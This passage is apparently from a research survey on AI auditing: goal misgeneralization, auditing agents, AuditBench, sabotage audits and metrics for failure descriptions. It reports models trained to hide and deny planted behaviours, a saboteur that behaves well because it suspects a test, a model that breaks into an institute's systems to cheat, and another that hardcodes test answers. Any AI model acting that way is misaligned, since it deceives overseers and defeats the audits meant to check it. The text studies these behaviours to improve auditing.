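In CoinRun, the game Langosco and colleagues used for their coin example, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin and must avoid enemies and obstacles on the way. During training the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that pursued the coin and one that ran right would take the same path, and no error on a training level could distinguish them. The agent sometimes dies or gets stuck, but those failures concern its skill, so analyzing them with a system like Bias-to-Text would reveal nothing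 about its goal.

Langosco and colleagues give a formula for inferring a goal from behaviour:

P(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) × P(R)

Here τ is the path the agent takes, P(R) is how plausible the goal R was beforehand, and p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take that path. On the training levels, p(τ | R) is the same for both goals, so the odds between them never change, however many levels an auditor watches. Moving the coin makes the two probabilities differ. If a coin-seeking agent would miss a moved coin in 5% of levels and a right-running agent in 45%, a single miss multiplies the odds in favour of the right-running goal by nine.

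Even on levels with moved coins, success rates can wrongly suggest that an agent is seeking the coin. A standard agent ran straight past coins, yet the paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that it got the coin in 59.13% of such levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The fault is easy to prevent once someone suspects it. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced it by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the last fifth of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere. But the coin's position is only one of many things that stayed the same throughout training, and someone has to think of varying it.

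An auditing model could take over that job, provided that its probes include inputs on which the two goals lead to different actions, the difference shows in the subject model's outputs, and the auditing model recognises and describes the pattern.

### Anthropic's auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic published *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, which describes three agents that look for faults in language models.

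The investigator looks for hidden goals by chatting with the subject model, searching its training data and examining its internal features. Anthropic tested it on a model that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this secret. In one published run, the investigator found that the model recommended bottled water too often. This was only a symptom, and the investigator had to name the goal behind it to succeed. It succeeded 13% of the time. Its main weakness was fixating on an early hypothesis. When another agent pooled the findings of many investigators, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic used the same test while developing the investigator.

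The evaluation agent builds a test for a behaviour that a researcher has already named. In 88% of runs, the test correctly separated a model with the behaviour from one without it. VentureBeat reports that the agent struggled with subtle behaviours, such as self-promotion, and with ones that are hard to trigger.

The red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with the subject model and looks for anything worrying, without needing to be told which behaviour to look for. It found seven of ten behaviours researchers had implanted in test models, although a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

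During the audit of Claude 4, this agent also unexpectedly found what Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" state, in which long conversations drift towards gratitude and mystical language. Nobody had implanted this behavior. But it is a pattern of speech, and the announcement doesn't trace it to a goal.

Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool for the same kind of work. The user supplies seed instructions, each describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then simulates everyone and everything the subject model interacts with. The auditor can send messages, invent tools and their results, and roll a conversation back to try another approach. Petri then picks out the most interesting transcripts. Anthropic tested 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions and elicited deception, subversion of human oversight and help with misuse.

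### AuditBench

Ten test models are too few for a good comparison of auditing tools. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show it while playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

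Half of the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversation transcripts that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, when asked, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on 9%.

The researchers therefore trained the models to deny their behaviour, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, the milder method, taught them to imitate answers with the confession edited out. KTO, the stronger method, also penalised the original confessions and reduced confession rates to about 2% and 1%.

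The auditing agent is Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits up to ten guesses. A run succeeds if an LLM judge decides that any guess captures the hidden behaviour. The agent can always chat with the subject model, and in most configurations it also has one extra tool, such as a batch tool, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 prompts at once. The researchers ran each configuration 16 times on every model, and the table shows some of the results.

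| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Batch text completion | Has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Batch user sampling | Has the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Batch prefilling | Writes the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| None | | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without batches | | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Supplies the 50 most concerning or bizarre transcripts | 30.9% |
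| Honesty steering | Shifts the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Batch text completion succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, but its success depended heavily on how the model was trained. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder denial training and 82.6% on those with KTO, so its average on transcript-trained models must have been about 31%. The tool probably does better on document-trained models because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 will produce similar text when asked to continue a document. The tool thus recovers training material, which helps only if that material describes the fault, and CoinRun levels contain no description of an agent that prefers running right.

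Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, the document-trained models with milder denial training, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, the transcript-trained models with KTO. Nine of the 12 extra tools lowered its success rate on the hardest group, and the best raised it by only 2.1 percentage points. Tools that examine a model's internal activity raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models trained with KTO.

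### Why good evidence may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. Some tools produced good evidence on their own but did little to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often leave a tool unused. In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the subject model's response, they often wrote an opening that the model would probably have produced anyway. The batch tools avoid both problems because one request generates dozens of varied prompts.

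Tools can also distract the agents that use them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the subject model only about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those agents used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents with Petri found models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone, but they found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Honesty steering did more harm because steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

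Agents can fail to identify a behaviour even when they have good evidence of it. One model hardcodes answers to programming tests and presents them as complete solutions. A sparse autoencoder picked up features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents asked the model generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Another model becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries describe this directly, but agents interpreted it as flattery.

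### Auditors who know there is something to find

In the test without the agent, a single-turn auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads all of a tool's outputs in one prompt and guesses ten behaviours. That prompt states that a planted behaviour exists and that the auditor's job is to find it. The agent's instructions and the message that tells it to keep going also state that a planted behaviour exists. The prompt for the helper model that writes the batches mentions the planted behaviour too.

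Telling the auditing model that a fault exists is reasonable for comparing tools, since every tool gets the same advantage. But it means AuditBench doesn't test whether the model would suspect a fault without being told. An agent that has been told that a fault exists will keep looking after a hundred ordinary answers, whereas one auditing a new product has to decide when to stop because it doesn't know whether there is anything to find.

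It also doesn't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. The instructions encourage the agent to finish with close to ten candidates if the evidence supports that many, and nine wrong guesses are not penalized. Suppose a company audits 100 models, five of which have a hidden behaviour, and the agent lists ten candidates for each. At a success rate of 58%, about three of the 1,000 candidates would be correct, and someone would have to investigate the rest.

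In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's internal work and added two benign versions. Anthropic's in-house Petri then produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in real audits, had two hours to judge the results and classified all five models correctly.

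The audit would have failed if Bowman had not read the highest-scoring transcripts. The automated summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteur models. Petri had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but combining thousands of results obscured this evidence, partly because the benign models also behaved erratically. The audit was still easier than a search for an unknown goal, because Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide it.

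### Probes on which the goals differ

AuditBench shows how much detecting a hidden behavior depends on finding the right input. The model that praises Anthropic researchers behaves normally with everyone else, and the agent rarely caught it through chat alone. In batch user sampling, the subject model wrote users' messages and produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training had featured such people. The agent then tried that kind of user and saw the model behave differently. With this method, the agent caught the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with the milder denial training.

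The same method would fail on a misgeneralized goal because it recovers situations from training, where the intended goal and the learned one produce the same behavior. Sampling typical levels from a CoinRun agent's training data would yield more levels with the coin at the right.

Random probes are unlikely to do much better when the two goals rarely lead to different behaviour. If one conversation in 1,000 separates the goals, 2,100 independent conversations will miss every such case about 12% of the time. If one in 10,000 does, they will miss every case about 81% of the time. For the same reason, Kempf and colleagues' pipelines missed a model's assumption that its user was a woman. A good auditing model should do better than random because it can reason about what training held constant, but what it tests also depends partly on its instructions. Petri's standard seed instructions mostly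 describe opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, which is one reason it missed behaviours like excessive concern for animals.

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) start from a written specification of how a model should behave and search for categories of user requests, described in plain language, that lead the model to violate it. The auditor doesn't have to name the fault beforehand, but the specification has to cover it.

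Sometimes the right probe comes about by accident. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once misconfigured a test of hacking skills so that no honest solution existed. Models normally get credit by solving the task, but here the subject model could get credit only by cheating. It tried so persistently that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into the institute's systems, which set off a security alert.

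### Behaviour that shows in the outputs

A test may miss a fault that appears once in several hundred answers. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) addresses this by adding a search to BLOOM, an auditing system that takes a description of a behaviour, invents scenarios for it, holds the conversations and scores them.

One half of the search improves the auditor's messages, using the scores of earlier attempts. The other half changes how the subject model picks each token of its answer:

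score = log p + β log q

Here p is the model's usual probability for a token, q is its probability when given a hidden prompt to show the behaviour, and β sets the strength of the steering. If β is 1, a token with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1 gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and one with p = 0.2 and q = 0.6 gets 0.12, so the second becomes twice as likely as the first. The method favours text that shows the behaviour but that the model might also have produced without the hidden prompt.

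Skapars and Manino tested eight behaviours on four small models. With the same amount of computing, their method drew out more of the behaviour than BLOOM in 30 of the 32 behaviour-model combinations. For Qwen3.5-4B, the average score for encouraging self-harm rose from 51% of the maximum to 100%. For six combinations, they also counted how many ordinary answers BLOOM needed before one scored as high as a steered answer. The number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5.

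These scores show that a short test can rank models wrongly. Under BLOOM, Qwen3.5-4B looked more than 30 points safer than Llama 3.2 3B on self-harm, delusions and medical advice, but the stronger search found them equally unsafe. The scores don't measure how often users would encounter the behaviour, since the steering makes it more common. The method also has to start from a description of the behaviour, so it could collect examples of a suspected goal but can't search for one that nobody suspects.

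A model may also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs was ordered to deploy another AI model without authorisation. It reasoned that this might be a test and that refusing could earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later, so it refused. The auditors could see this motive only because the reasoning was written out. From the final answer alone, the saboteur would have looked like a model that follows the rules.

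Skapars and Manino warn that BLOOM's invented scenarios can be artificial, so a capable model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. They suggest starting from real users' messages and holding conversations of ten or more turns. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. They survey methods that examine a model's internals. In AuditBench, these methods helped least on the models with the strongest denial training.

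Goal misgeneralization can occur without deception. The CoinRun agent runs past the coin, and an auditor who tested it on the right level would see this at once. Concealment becomes a problem if a more capable model learns a wrong goal and understands that revealing it would lead to retraining.

According to Treutlein and colleagues, Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report already cites audits of this kind as evidence that current Claude models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work. But the saboteurs in the blind test had not been trained to hide their goals, so the test doesn't show whether an audit would catch a model that does.

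### A goal the auditing model can name

Seeing the CoinRun agent miss a coin doesn't show which goal it is pursuing. In training, the coin was beside a wall at the end of the level, so the agent might have learned to run right or to look for a tall wall. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to establish that it had learned to run right. The failure description "ignores coins" would be true, but an engineer couldn't use it to predict what the agent would do in a level with a wall in the middle.

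Another of their agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had evidently learned to follow colour more than shape. Whether that is a fault depends on whether its designers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things, and watching the agent can't reveal which they wanted. An auditing model therefore needs a statement of the intended goal that is precise enough to cover cases absent from training.

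The agents in AuditBench didn't have to make this judgement, because their instructions told them that the behaviour was unwanted. They still mistook growing enthusiasm for flattery. A language model's possible goals are also harder to tell apart than reaching a coin and reaching a wall. A model that agrees with users may be trying to please them, avoid arguments or get a high rating, and these goals lead to the same answer to most questions.

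### Has an audit found one?

AuditBench, BLOOM-WILT and Anthropic's announcement of its agents report no case in which an auditing model discovered a misgeneralized goal that nobody had suspected. Someone may have made such a discovery elsewhere. The investigator agent came closest, but researchers had planted the goal in question.

The best unplanned finding in AuditBench is that some models didn't stop at the end of an answer and went on to write the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this after building the first version of their models, when they had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts of the agent's investigations for behaviours they hadn't planted. The behaviour appeared in 20.3% of the transcripts, nearly all of them from models trained with KTO.

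The researchers traced it to a bug. In an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs, the text the model was supposed to imitate was a user's message. They confirmed the cause by correcting the data and retraining the models, which reduced the rate in the worst affected model from 66.3% of responses to 0.6%. The discovery was real, but the models had learned what they were trained to do on faulty data, whereas in goal misgeneralization the training data contains no mistake. The scan also flagged other unplanned behaviours, but the researchers could not reliably reproduce any of them in about 17,000 further samples.

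The cheating that UK AISI saw is closer to goal misgeneralization, since the model skilfully pursued something its testers didn't want. However, the testers learned of it from a security alert. Calling it goal misgeneralization would also require knowing what the model's training had rewarded, because a model rewarded for cheating would only be doing what it was trained to do.

A more direct test could use agents like those of Langosco and colleagues. Researchers could train one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and a second with the coin moved in a few levels, so that both play ordinary levels well. They would give an auditing model both agents, a description of the intended goal and a level editor, without hinting that either agent has a fault. They would then count how often the auditing model identifies the first agent's unintended goal and how often it wrongly attributes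 one to the second. They would need a new game, because papers about CoinRun have been online since 2021 and the auditing model may have been trained on them.

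## How the descriptions are scored, and what the scores miss

AuditBench counts a run as a success if any of ten guesses captures the planted behaviour, while MultiMon counts how many new failures a description produces. A description can do well by one standard and badly by the other, so results from different systems are hard to compare. *What could go wrong?* (2024) treats describing a vision model's errors as a separate task, and reports that earlier methods produced such descriptions without evaluating them quantitatively.

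Most of the systems covered so far use one or more of five kinds of score.

| Score | Used in | What it rewards | How a poor description can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with a known answer | SynD5, VisDiffBench, AuditBench | Naming what the researchers planted or wrote down | The auditing model already knew the answer, or the judge accepts a near miss |
| Power to separate two sets | D5, VisDiff, the blind tests before and after a change | Being true of one set more often than of the other | It names something that merely accompanies the failure |
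| Success at producing new failures | MultiMon | Being a good recipe for failures | It covers one corner of the failure |
| Success at predicting behaviour on new inputs | SAIA | Telling in advance which inputs will score high or low | The new inputs contain the same coincidence as the old ones |
| Ratings of relevance or interest | OpenD5, the comparison of Gemini versions | Being useful to someone if true | It is false |

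### Three poor descriptions of the Waterbirds failure

Suppose a validation set has 200 waterbirds, 100 over land and 100 over water. The classifier mislabels 40 of those over land and 10 of those over water. The right description, "waterbirds over land", is true of 80% of the errors and 40% of the correctly classified images, so its validity is 0.40. The classifier mislabels 40% of the images that fit the description.

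The next three descriptions are worse. In this hypothetical example, half of the land images show bamboo, with the same error rate as the rest, and branches appear in 70 land images and 10 water images but don't affect the classifier.

- "Birds outdoors" is too broad. It fits all 200 images and covers every error, but only 25% of the images it fits are errors, and its validity is 0.
- "Waterbirds in bamboo" is too narrow. It covers only 40% of the errors, but 40% of the images it fits are errors, the same as for the right description. Its validity is 0.20.
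- "Waterbirds near branches" is merely correlated with the failure. It covers 58% of the errors, 36% of the images it fits are errors, and its validity is 0.24.

Ranking by coverage alone would put "birds outdoors" first, and the error rate alone doesn't distinguish bamboo from the right description. Ranking by validity puts the right description first, but it places branches above bamboo, even though only bamboo is part of the real cause. Testing on newly generated images may not expose this mistake, because most waterbirds near branches will also be over land.

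### When errors are rare

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether 18 scores favour broad or narrow descriptions. They took the list of inputs that a correct description fits and either removed half at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow, or doubled the list with other inputs, to imitate one that is too broad. A sound score should drop in both cases. They studied descriptions of single neurons, but the same arithmetic applies to model failures if "the neuron is active" is replaced with "the subject model errs".

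Only F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve reliably dropped both when the researchers added inputs and when they removed them. Coverage never dropped when they added inputs, and AUC dropped for only 59% of neurons. When they removed inputs, the equivalent of the error rate dropped for only 46% of neurons.

Validity isn't on their list, but it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, and balanced accuracy also failed the test for broad descriptions. Validity can hide false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a model gets 100 of 10,000 inputs wrong. A description that fits only those 100 has a validity of 1. One that also fits 100 inputs the model gets right has a validity of 1 − 100/9,900 = 0.99, although half of its warnings are false alarms and its F1 is only 0.67. VisDiffBench avoids this problem because its paired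 sets are the same size, but the problem will affect anyone who compares a good model's few errors with its many successes.

Tests on newly generated inputs tend to favour narrow descriptions, because the prompts cover only some of the inputs that matter. Oikarinen and colleagues class MAIA's score as a close variant of a score with this bias. SAIA's test is less prone to it because half of its new images lack the named attribute. If the description were just "bamboo", some of those images would probably show other forests, and the classifier would fail on them too.

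### How far automatic judges agree with people

Zhong and colleagues first graded D3 with BERTScore, a program that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning. The worst version of the system scored 0.899 and the best scored 0.930. When the researchers checked by hand, they had found close matches on 4 of the 54 tasks for the worst version and 41 for the best.

BERTScore also ranked two systems in the wrong order. It gave 0.916 to the control that could only repeat descriptions from the training data, and 0.907 to the system with a verifier but no fine-tuning. When scored by hand, the control had close matches on 10 tasks and the other system on 17. BERTScore may have given the control credit for the 21 tasks on which its best answer was merely correlated with the right one.

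LLM judges come closer to human grades. Dunlap and colleagues report that GPT-4's grades on 200 descriptions from VisDiffBench had a correlation of 0.80 with the average of four annotators. In the 2026 driving study, Truetsch and colleagues graded over 1,000 descriptions by hand, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model, gave the same grade 80.3% of the time. Correlation and exact agreement are different measures, so these figures don't show which judge is better.

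The grades from gpt-oss and the human grader differed by 0.104 on average, on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. Almost all their disagreements were by half a point, since the average would have been 0.099 if all of them had been. Each half-point disagreement involves a partial match, the grade a slightly broad or narrow description would normally get, so the judge is least reliable when a description is nearly right.

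The choice of judge can also change a score a lot. When Zhong and colleagues replaced Claude with a version of GPT-3 as the judge on SynD5, the GPT-3-based system's accuracy fell from 12% to 6%, but the system's goal and verifier helped under both judges.

People also disagree, especially about relevance. When three of the D5 researchers rated how relevant descriptions were to the user's goal, the average rank correlation between their ratings was 0.71. The correlation with the researchers' ratings was 0.45 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for crowdworkers.

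### When the answer key is a published finding

If there is no planted failure, researchers can compare an agent's conclusions with experts' published findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, from March 2026, examines how this can mislead. Its agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, works out what the components of a language model do. In one task, it studies how GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Experts had already identified the attention heads involved (components that move information between words) and grouped them by function.

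The agent studied each component with an average of 14 tool calls. GPT-5 then judged which of the experts' descriptions the agent's conclusion matched. Across six published analyses, the agent looked competitive with the experts. But a much simpler system, which read the results of a fixed set of experiments and answered in one pass, did about as well. The judge's task is also multiple choice, so a vague description can be matched correctly by luck. One of the six analyses has only two groups of components, so a random guess would be correct about half the time.

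Some of the experts' answers were doubtful. They labelled one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as attending to the previous token, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. When the researchers checked 150 other texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. A score based on the published label would penalise the agent for noticing the problem, as D3's grading did on the SUBJ dataset.

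In other cases the agent may not have needed its experiments. Claude could list the heads in the Mary and John task, with their positions and functions, without running any, and GPT-5 also showed signs of knowing them. This was easy to overlook because during the analysis Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes. On another task, Claude didn't recall the paper but could guess an algorithm close to the published one.

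To test whether Claude was using the evidence, the researchers mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Accuracy barely changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mix, then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain Claude's success. Accuracy may have held up before that point because Claude was relying on memory, or because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

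The paper proposes a score that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers swap the weights that determine where a head attends (KQ), then separately those that determine what it passes on (OV), and define the distance between two heads as:

distance = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the swap leaves the model's next-word probabilities unchanged. A silhouette score measures how well the agent grouped the heads. It runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when heads are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. Across five tasks, the experts' groups scored 0.02 to 0.21, the agent's averaged −0.13 to 0.07, and random groups scored −0.28 to −0.18. On four of the five tasks, higher-scoring groupings also agreed more with the experts'.

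The researchers call this a proof of concept that leaves some of the pitfalls unsolved. It doesn't detect memorisation, since an agent that recited the experts' groups would score as well as the experts. It also scores only the grouping, so an agent could describe a group's function wrongly without lowering its score.

An auditor could use a similar swap to check a failure description, for example by replacing the bamboo behind a waterbird with broadleaf forest and comparing the classifier's outputs. If the outputs hardly changed, one description should cover both backgrounds, and "waterbirds in bamboo" would be too narrow.

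### Counting missed failures

Calculating the share of failures that an audit misses requires knowing how many exist, and nobody knows that for an ordinary model. Researchers can plant a failure so that they know of at least one, which is how Kempf and colleagues knew that their pipelines had missed the gender assumption. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their other scores cover only the differences a pipeline reports. Even with a planted failure, the count is incomplete because the model may have other faults, as the AuditBench models did.

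Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, built a partial answer key without planting any failures. They used 4,900 maths problems already labelled with 49 school standards, and counted a standard as a known failure if the model got at least a third of its problems wrong. GPT-4o had one such standard, which covered 11.2% of its errors. The other 89% were outside the answer key, so a method could miss every pattern among them without lowering its score.

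They then tested whether automatic methods could recover the known failures of several models, on these problems and on two parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. A language model, o3-mini, graded the best match for each known failure from 1 to 5, and its grades agreed well with one human judge's (weighted kappa of 0.74 or 0.84, depending on the weighting). The simplest method prompted GPT-4o with all the errors to find what they had in common. It beat an adapted version of D5, which also uses the correct answers, in six of seven comparisons.

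But this measure doesn't penalise wrong descriptions, so it favours a method that lists whatever topics appear among the errors. The simple method's best result, 4.47, was for GPT-3.5's errors on the maths part of MMLU. All five subjects in that part counted as known failures, so a method that just listed them would have got a full score without using any information about which answers were wrong.

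*What could go wrong?* searches a fixed list of sentences for those that describe conditions where a vision model does badly. We can count how many of those sentences the search misses, but not the failures that no sentence on the list describes.

### Measuring novelty

The simplest evidence that a description is new is that it surprised the researchers, and D5, VisDiff and SAIA all rely on this for some of their findings. But surprise depends on how much the researchers already knew, so a finding that surprises them may be familiar to someone in another field.

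Zhong and colleagues also rated descriptions for novelty, giving each 0, 1 or 2 points according to how hard it would be to think of within about five minutes without seeing the data. For an airline comparing bad reviews with good ones, "contain more negative language" gets 0 and "mention a language barrier with the crew members" gets 2. "Fails on waterbirds over land" would get 0 from anyone who knew how Sagawa and colleagues made the pictures. The raters agreed less about novelty (a kappa of 0.37) than about relevance (0.56).

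Kempf and colleagues also included novelty among the criteria when they had language models rate how interesting each description was. The models were to assume that each description was true, so a false description can outrank a true one if it sounds more interesting. Serious findings can also get lower ratings than they deserve. For example, the description of Qwen's harmful advice averaged only 2.67 out of 5.

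A control that withholds the evidence, such as MultiMon's, is more objective, but how well it works depends on its prompt. Claude recited the published attention heads only when the researchers asked directly. The noise test is a version of the same control that removes the evidence gradually.

### Do the descriptions help people?

Few studies test whether descriptions of a model's failures help the people who use it. In a 2023 experiment, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues taught people descriptions of where an AI model fails. The lessons improved people's accuracy when an object detector helped them classify images, but not when GPT-3.5 helped them answer MMLU questions. In a follow-up, Stringham and colleagues asked people whether they would use the AI for each question. They thought accuracy was the wrong measure, because someone may know that the model will fail on a question and still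 be unable to answer it.

Twenty participants judged 20 questions, studied descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen improved. The effect was large (Cohen's d = 0.88, p = 0.0009), and people without graduate-level computer science training gained more than those with it (0.20, compared with 0.11).

The study had no control group that saw the questions twice without the lesson, so practice may explain part of the gain. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the descriptions, so people may have learned something about how capable GPT-3.5 was in general, as well as where it failed. The researchers recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends as participants, after a pilot with crowdworkers produced many unusable answers.

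The lesson made people worse on four subjects. Accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning questions and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues found that people had apparently applied descriptions to questions they didn't clearly fit. An accurate description can still mislead readers who can't tell which cases it covers.

In the user study for *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared the system with its predecessor on a bear species classifier and chose which they preferred for coherence, coverage, insight and overall experience. These preferences don't measure whether the error slices were correct. *Domino* (2022) left controlled user studies to future work and checked whether its descriptions contained the exact name of the planted slice or a synonym.

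In *Clarify* (2024), as in the study by Johnson and colleagues, people write the descriptions. Non-experts look at a model's mistakes, type a short phrase such as "red", and use CLIP to see how well the phrase separates out the errors. This tests how well people propose descriptions. To find out whether automatic descriptions help with repairs, researchers would have to give them to one group of engineers and only the misclassified examples to another, then compare the models each group produced.

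## What the auditing model overlooks or invents

Auditing models make mistakes, which can end up in their descriptions of failures. A captioning model may leave out the detail that matters (omission) or mention something that isn't in the picture (invention). An auditing model may also misread an input the same way the subject model does, and so mark a wrong answer as right (shared blindness).

Suppose an auditor captions 200 photographs of laptops, 100 at desks and 100 elsewhere, and the classifier gets 50 of the desk photographs and 10 of the others wrong. None of the photographs shows a television, but the captioning model mentions one in 27% of the desk captions and 2% of the others. "TV" then appears in the captions of 23% of the misclassified images and 11% of the rest. The difference between these rates gives "TV" a validity of 0.12, the same as the average for the D5 descriptions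 that passed human checking.

"Desk" would have a much higher validity, 0.48, if the captions always mentioned desks. If they leave desks out, "TV" may be the best clue the proposer has. The proposer then suggests "laptops in rooms with a TV", a familiar kind of scene, and CLIP compares this description with the pictures. CLIP probably scores a picture of a desk with a monitor as more similar to "a TV" than a picture of a park bench, so the false description could pass, and the engineer would then collect pictures of televisions.

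### Symbal: errors that captioning models repeat

*Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case much like this one. LLaVA-1.5-7B was 13.5 times as likely to mention a nonexistent TV when the picture contained a desk. The Symbal system searches a set of images and captions for false statements that tend to accompany a particular visual feature, and it doesn't need access to the captioning model.

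The first stage looks for the false statement. Symbal splits the captions into sentences and groups those with similar meanings. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model, checks each sentence against its image and outputs 1 for accurate or 0 for inaccurate. Symbal picks the group with the lowest average score and uses a language model to name what the sentences in that group have in common, such as a TV.

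To find the visual cue, the second stage of Symbal takes the images whose captions contain a sentence from that group, clusters similar images, and picks the cluster in which the sentences are most often false. It then names what those images share, such as a desk. For everyday photographs, the best version bases this name on new captions from another model, and those captions can contain the same kind of error that Symbal is meant to detect.

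To test the system, the researchers built SymbalBench by inserting false sentences into the captions of 420 datasets, 360 of photographs and 60 of chest X-rays. In one dataset, the captions falsely mention handbags more often when the picture shows a bus. In the X-ray datasets, the false statement is about a disease, and the visual cue that makes it more likely is a medical device. A method succeeds if its top five guesses for the false statement and its top five guesses for the cue each include the right one.

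Symbal succeeded on 63.8% of the datasets, compared with at most 17.1% for language models given the whole task in one prompt. Those models could read only a sample of each dataset, which may explain part of the gap. A test on the photographs is better evidence for Symbal's design because it used the same models with and without the grouping step. The system found the visual cue in 69.7% of datasets with that step and 16.9% without it.

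The average also combines very different results for photographs (69.7%) and X-rays (28.3%). Some of the planted errors for the photographs are odd, such as captions that mention an elephant when the picture shows a bowl. A checker should spot these more easily than a false mention of something plausible, such as a TV.

Varma and colleagues then ran Symbal on captions without planted errors. The table shows some of the patterns it found, including one in ShareGPT4V, a public dataset of model-written captions.

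| Source of captions | False mention | Visual cue | Times likelier with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TV | Desk | 13.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Handbag | Bus | 3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | TV | Computer monitor | 22.2 |
| AyaVision-8B | Vase | Couch | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Text | Sign | 4.6 |
| ShareGPT4V | Printer | Computer monitor | 121 |

These ratios don't show how common the errors are. The ratio of 121 could come from a handful of captions if false printers almost never appear without a monitor. The validation is also partly circular, because the same Qwen model found the false statements and counted them. If Qwen misses small handbags next to buses, it will wrongly report a captioning error and then confirm it. The researchers checked only the handbag pattern against a person, who looked at 215 pictures of buses and agreed with Qwen about the handbags in 96.3% of cases.

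Developers use ShareGPT4V to train vision-language models, so its errors may spread to models that later serve as auditors or as subject models.

Symbal could also help resolve doubts about earlier audits. For example, running it on ClipCap's captions might show whether ClipCap invented the surfers that Bias-to-Text reported.

### What captions leave out

Captioning models learn from captions in which people leave out whatever seems obvious or unimportant. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, people captioned 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions used for COCO, two captions mentioned something absent and two mentioned what happened before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. Requiring longer captions produced more of what people already tended to mention, but not the missing details.

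An auditor can ask a captioning model about lighting, camera angle or missing objects, but the model may then invent details instead of omitting them. LLaVA-1.5's training data includes text from GPT-4, which was instructed to mention counts and positions. Counting words appeared in 12.4% of the training examples, but a manual check suggested that only 6.0% counted something visible. Many of the others contained wrong counts.

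Omissions in a reference caption can also make a correct caption look wrong. On the photographs in SymbalBench, giving Symbal human-written reference captions lowered its success rate from 69.7% to 51.9%. Varma and colleagues think this is because the reference captions contain little information. A checker that treats a short reference caption as complete may reject a true sentence about something the reference omits.

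### What CLIP can't verify

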